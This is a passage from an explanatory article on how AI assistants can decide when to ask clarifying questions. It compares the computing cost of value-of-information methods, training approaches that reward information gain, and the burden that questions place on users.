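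The gap probably overstates the benefit of asking. The agents chose their own behaviour at each step, so those that asked may have faced easier ambiguities. For each ambiguity, the simulated user also had a prepared clue that was certain to identify the right candidate, and there was no penalty for asking questions. Tao and colleagues left out subjective preferences, where the user may have no such clue to give.

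Some research agents already ask questions before they start, but usually because they are prompted to. *IntentRL* (2026) compares its trained questioner with OpenAI's recommended set-up, in which a separate model asks for clarification before the research begins. In *IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive research agents, the prompt states that a question may improve the report but also burdens the user. The model then decides whether to ask, with a limit of two questions. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found a correlation between better clarifying questions and better reports, but an easy topic could lead to both.

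Many users would rather not answer such questions every time. The research-agent users Balepur and colleagues surveyed disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for each query. Tix's participants were much more positive, but they answered three questions about a single page, and most didn't use AI regularly. MyScholarQA asks users to check a profile once and then choose from a list of proposed actions for each report. One participant said this let them "do what I cannot express in a perfect way". A saved profile can reduce questions about lasting tastes, such as a preference for tables, but it won't reveal which operation this report is about.

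## Can the calculation be made cheap enough?

Choosing questions by VoI can be impractical for three reasons. Scoring one round of questions may take too much computing, planning several questions ahead may take far more, and answering may take more of the user's time than the improvement is worth. Faster computers would ease the first problem, but they would only slightly extend how far ahead an assistant can plan and would not reduce the time the user spends answering.

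### Three hundred model calls

With five hypotheses and five candidate questions, an assistant that works like REVOIR has to consider 25 pairs, each made up of a question and a simulated reply. For each pair, the model writes the reply, scores the five hypotheses for consistency with it, writes a new draft, and judges that draft against each hypothesis. This takes 1 + 5 + 1 + 5 = 12 calls to the model, or 300 for all the pairs, and 25 of those calls produce complete drafts. Writing the hypotheses and questions and estimating the value of acting now add about a dozen more calls.

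For a 500-word speech, the model writes 12,500 words of drafts to decide whether to ask one question. The judge reads each draft five times, which adds 62,500 words of reading. A 5,000-word research report would take ten times as much writing and reading, and each draft might need its own searches.

The wait can still be short because the 25 pairs don't depend on each other, so a company with enough computers can run them all at once. The user then waits for one reply, one round of scoring, one draft and one round of judging.

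Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that with the small Llama model, REVOIR used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the word limits, while ReAct used 2,600. They don't explain which calls REVOIR's count covers, and it looks too low. At the lowest limits, REVOIR asked roughly two questions, so it made about three decisions. If those decisions took 900 calls, each call would have averaged about 12 tokens, fewer than the scoring instructions alone contain.

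They leave computing out of the penalty for asking because they assume it costs little compared with the user's time. Even so, to save computing, they tested the full range of word limits only on the small model.

EIG takes much less compute because it needs no drafts. With five questions and five hypotheses, BED-LLM's estimate takes 25 calls, each returning only the probabilities of a few letters. REIGN, the version of REVOIR that measures uncertainty, also needs no drafts, but it takes 150 calls because it simulates replies and scores hypotheses.

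### Planning several questions ahead

To look two questions ahead, the assistant must propose five more questions after each of the 25 simulated replies and simulate five replies to each question. The second step therefore has 625 pairs, with 7,500 calls and 625 drafts. A third step would have 15,625 pairs.

Cleverer programming can't remove this growth in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the planner can't fully observe the situation, so the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists know of no method that solves all such problems quickly, and most believe none exists.

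Their result covers situations that change as the planner acts. A user whose preference stays fixed is a simpler case, but Hyafil and Rivest had already shown in 1976 that a version of it is hard too. They proved that choosing yes/no questions to identify an item on a finite list, using as few as possible on average, is NP-complete, so again no known method is both exact and fast for every list.

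Most methods are therefore greedy, meaning they pick whichever question looks best now. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) shows that this is nearly as good as planning ahead if a question's expected benefit never rises as answers come in, whatever the answers are.

If questions also never do harm on average, choosing k questions greedily achieves at least 63% of the improvement of the best k-question plan. At each step, the best plan's remaining advantage comes from k questions, none of which is worth more than the best question available now, so asking that question removes at least 1/k of the advantage on average. After k questions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original advantage is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

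The same condition reduces computation. If a question's value can only fall, its new score can't exceed its old one. The assistant can therefore rescore the question that ranked highest last time and stop if it still beats the old scores of the others. When that happens, the turn takes 60 calls instead of 300. Golovin and Krause call this lazy evaluation.

One measure that meets the condition is the total probability of the hypotheses that the answers have ruled out, provided each hypothesis allows only one answer to each question. EIG doesn't meet it. In the first version of the retirement speech, asking about tone would gain 0.72 bits. If the assistant first learns that the managing director is coming, the tone becomes less certain, and the same question would then gain 0.92 bits. If each answer depends only on the user's preference, the gain can't rise on average. This weaker property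 gives the 63% guarantee for a questionnaire that the assistant fixes in advance, but not for an assistant that adapts its questions to the answers.

VoI can fail much worse than this. The satirical song beats an ordinary speech only for users who like both singing and teasing, so asking about either taste alone is worth 0. But once a user has said yes to singing, asking about teasing is worth 0.25, because half of those users will want the song and gain 0.5 from it.

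A greedy assistant never gets that far, so it gains nothing. A better plan is to ask about singing, then ask about teasing only if the answer is yes. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, this plan incurs an average penalty of 0.075 and gains 0.125. Looking two questions ahead would find this plan but miss a song that required three tastes.

An assistant that writes its own questions can combine two into one, which theories about fixed lists of questions don't account for. It can ask "Would he enjoy a song that makes fun of him?", which settles both matters at once. This question is worth 0.125 and incurs a single penalty of 0.05, and a one-step estimate values it correctly. Writing better candidate questions may therefore solve the problem with less computation than deeper planning, at least when the user can answer the combined question.

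Golovin and Krause's guarantee requires a fixed set of questions, known probabilities and a fixed measure of benefit. But BED-LLM and REVOIR generate new questions and hypotheses at every turn, and take their probabilities from a language model, so those probabilities may be inconsistent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof about unlucky drafts covers only one question at a time and assumes that the assistant updates its belief correctly. Nobody seems to have proved that choosing questions in this way produces a nearly optimal sequence for preferences expressed in language.

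### What the shortcuts give up

The simplest way to make fewer calls is to have the model score all five hypotheses in one call and make all five judgements in another. Each pair then takes four calls instead of 12, for a total of 100, though one score may influence the next. In the breakfast test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared scoring 16 possible preferences together with scoring each in a separate call. With example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 55.8% of new users' preferences when it scored them together and 56.0% when it scored them separately. Without examples, scoring them together was slightly better for new users (51.0% against 49.5%) and slightly worse for known ones. Scoring them together doesn't seem to have made the results much worse, though the versions also differed in how they reused earlier scores.

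Scoring outlines would save more time, since a 50-word outline takes a tenth as long to write as a 500-word speech. REVOIR did something similar when it scored plans in the breakfast test. This works when the preferences show up in the plan. An outline can show which stories a speech will tell, or which operations a medical report will cover, but not whether the jokes are funny. An outline that lists "affectionate teasing" will score well with a user who wants that, even if the model then writes teasing that nobody would enjoy. The assistant would then overestimate the value of asking about tone.

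Limiting users to a few set answers removes the need to simulate replies. As in BED-LLM, the program reads the probability of each option under each hypothesis, then updates the belief by arithmetic. Suppose the assistant also writes five drafts, one for each hypothesis, and judges each draft against all five hypotheses. With five questions, that takes 5 calls for the drafts, 25 for the judgements and 25 for the answer probabilities, or 55 in total. A sixth question would add five calls instead of 60.

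If each answer depends only on the user's preference, planning ahead then requires no more calls, because the program can work out the value of any sequence of these questions from the numbers it already has. With five questions and five drafts, it can check every plan.

The assistant can no longer anticipate a draft written for a particular answer. In the earlier example, such a draft was the only benefit of asking whether the speech should be about the work or the person. The assistant can still write something new after the real reply, so this can only lead it to choose a worse question or wrongly decide not to ask. Users also lose the chance to volunteer something that isn't among the options.

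The five drafts also make it easy to calculate Raiffa and Schlaifer's ceiling, the value of learning the user's preference outright. In the example with two drafts, this ceiling is 0.825 − 0.60 = 0.225. When the ceiling is lower than the penalty for one question, the assistant can skip the rest of the calculation. The ceiling doesn't account for preferences missing from the sample.

The option that takes the least computation is to show the model the candidate questions and let it pick. Choudhury and colleagues found that how well this works depends on the model. Averaged over the three categories of Twenty Questions, GPT-4o won 54% of games this way, compared with 41% when it asked questions freely and 81% with BED-LLM. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 34%, 33% and 70%. Both models date from 2024, and a current one may be better at choosing among its own questions.

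| Method | Model calls | Complete drafts | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step VoI | 300 | 25 | Questions useful only together |
| Scores and judgements in groups | 100 | 25 | Scores may influence each other |
| Outlines | 300, mostly shorter | 0 | Quality of the writing |
| Five fixed drafts, set answers | 55 | 5 | Drafts tailored to an answer |
| EIG, set answers | 25 | 0 | Effect on the finished work |
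| Model picks a question | 1 | 0 | Any estimate of value |

### Training a model to ask

A developer can also do the calculation during training, so that the finished model asks good questions without repeating the calculation. Three research groups published training methods in 2026 that reward information gain.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on Twenty Questions. After each answer, a program reads the probability the model assigns to the true item. The reward for the question is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, in addition to a reward for winning. If an answer raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04, the reward for the question is 2 bits. Like the forecaster's logarithmic utility, this reward would equal EIG on average if the model's probabilities were accurate.

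| Success in Twenty Questions | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Reward for winning only | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Reward for information as well | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters and no special training, won 14.4% of the same games. Auzina and colleagues also report that the gains carried over to customer service and personalization.

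Their reward is the same as EIG, except that a question scores 0 instead of a negative amount when its answer lowers the probability of the truth. This worked best in their tests, but it overvalues noisy questions. Asking whether the managing director is coming to the party gains 0.03 bits on average, but appears to gain 0.13 if we count the misleading answers as 0. The tone question still gains 0.72, since a reliable answer never misleads.

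*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model separately for asking questions that get useful replies and for knowing when to ask. The first reward is based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct final answer. For the second, the model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous one or for asking about a clear one.

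The tests of CIGAsk used questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's tax losses that omits the year when the table lists two. With CIGAsk, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.581 after ordinary fine-tuning, which taught it never to ask for clarification. Reinforcement learning took about 22 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

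The trained model, CIGAsk, asked questions about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. The same model with a ReAct prompt asked more often about clear requests (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%). Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same share, about six in ten of the conversations in which CIGAsk asked a question didn't need one. Users might find that tiresome, even though the answers are better.

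The third method, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, is for agents that modify orders or book services, where a wrong guess can lead to a wrong action. It raised their success rate with very few extra exchanges.

Auzina and colleagues' method and CIGAsk both need the correct result during training, and CIGAsk also needs a label showing whether each request is ambiguous. A request for a retirement speech comes with no correct result and no such label. A developer could use a simulated user's hidden preferences instead, as M R and colleagues did when they rewarded a model for recovering hidden details of a photograph. But the model would then learn to serve simulated users.

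A model trained to ask questions can do worse than one that doesn't ask, if the training signal is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted Reflection-DPO, the training method from the breakfast test, to ambiguous factual questions. The trained model asked two to three questions per conversation and scored 0.45 for correctness, while the untrained model answered at once and scored 0.495. The researchers suspect that the training favoured questions that made a terse reference answer more probable but did little to improve a full answer in the model's own words. They also had few training examples.

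A trained model's behavior also depends on the penalty for asking questions that was used in training. With REVOIR, a developer can change the penalty for each user, so that it asks one user five questions and another none. To get the same flexibility from a trained model, the developer would have to vary the penalty during training and tell the model which one applied.

### The burden on the user

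These savings in computation don't make a question quicker for the user to answer. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study how many questions an assistant should ask when each question burdens the user and each answer helps the assistant guess the rest.

In their model, each user has n yes/no preferences. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has a probability p of departing from the group's pattern. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the others. The user's utility is

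U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs as much as a right guess is worth, so it pays only through what it reveals about the other preferences.

Suppose there are ten preferences and p is 0.1. If the groups are equally large, an assistant that asks nothing guesses half the preferences correctly, for a utility of 5. One question usually reveals the group, and utility rises to 7.4. If p is close to 0.5, knowing the group hardly helps, and the assistant should ask nothing.

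Now suppose that nine users in ten belong to one group. If the assistant gives everyone what the larger group likes, the average utility is 8.2. Asking about any of the ten preferences can't improve on that, because even if the first answer revealed the user's group for certain, the assistant would still have to guess the other nine preferences at 90% accuracy, for a utility of 8.1.

| | Typical users | Atypical users | Average |
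|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Ask about two preferences | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Ask which group the user belongs to | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Asking no questions gives the highest average utility but leaves one user in ten with almost nothing they want. The assistant in this model already knows exactly how common each taste is, so better sampling wouldn't help these users. An assistant that maximizes expected utility neglects them because they are rare.

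In the last row, one direct question would lower the average user's utility by 0.2 and raise an atypical user's from 1 to 8. Park and colleagues rule such questions out because the groups may have no clear names and users may not want to reveal details such as their financial situation. But for some tasks a direct question is easy to ask. For example, "Is there anything unusual about this party?" would identify the family that expects a prayer.

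They also consider objectives that give extra weight to the worst-off users, and test them on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which two kinds each person ranked highest, and each question subtracted the value of 0.3 correct guesses from the utility. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number was nine with a moderately strong aversion to inequality, and ten with a stronger one, which means asking about every kind.

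More concern for the worst-off doesn't always mean asking more questions. In the model with two groups, the best number of questions can rise at first and then fall back to zero as that concern grows. This happens because each question lowers a user's utility by as much as a correct guess raises it, so asking about everything would leave every user with a utility of 0. In the sushi test, the answers added more utility than the questions took away, so asking everyone everything still left each person with a utility of 7.

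Park and colleagues assume that every question burdens every user equally. But someone writing in a second language may take longer to answer, and may also have tastes that the assistant is likely to guess wrongly. A fixed penalty would underestimate both the burden of a question on this user and its potential benefit to them.

An optional question could reduce the conflict. The assistant could write the speech at once and add a line inviting the user to mention anything unusual about the party. Typical users could ignore the line, and the others could get a new draft by replying once. For a long report, where a wasted draft takes an hour to read, putting the optional question first would make more sense.
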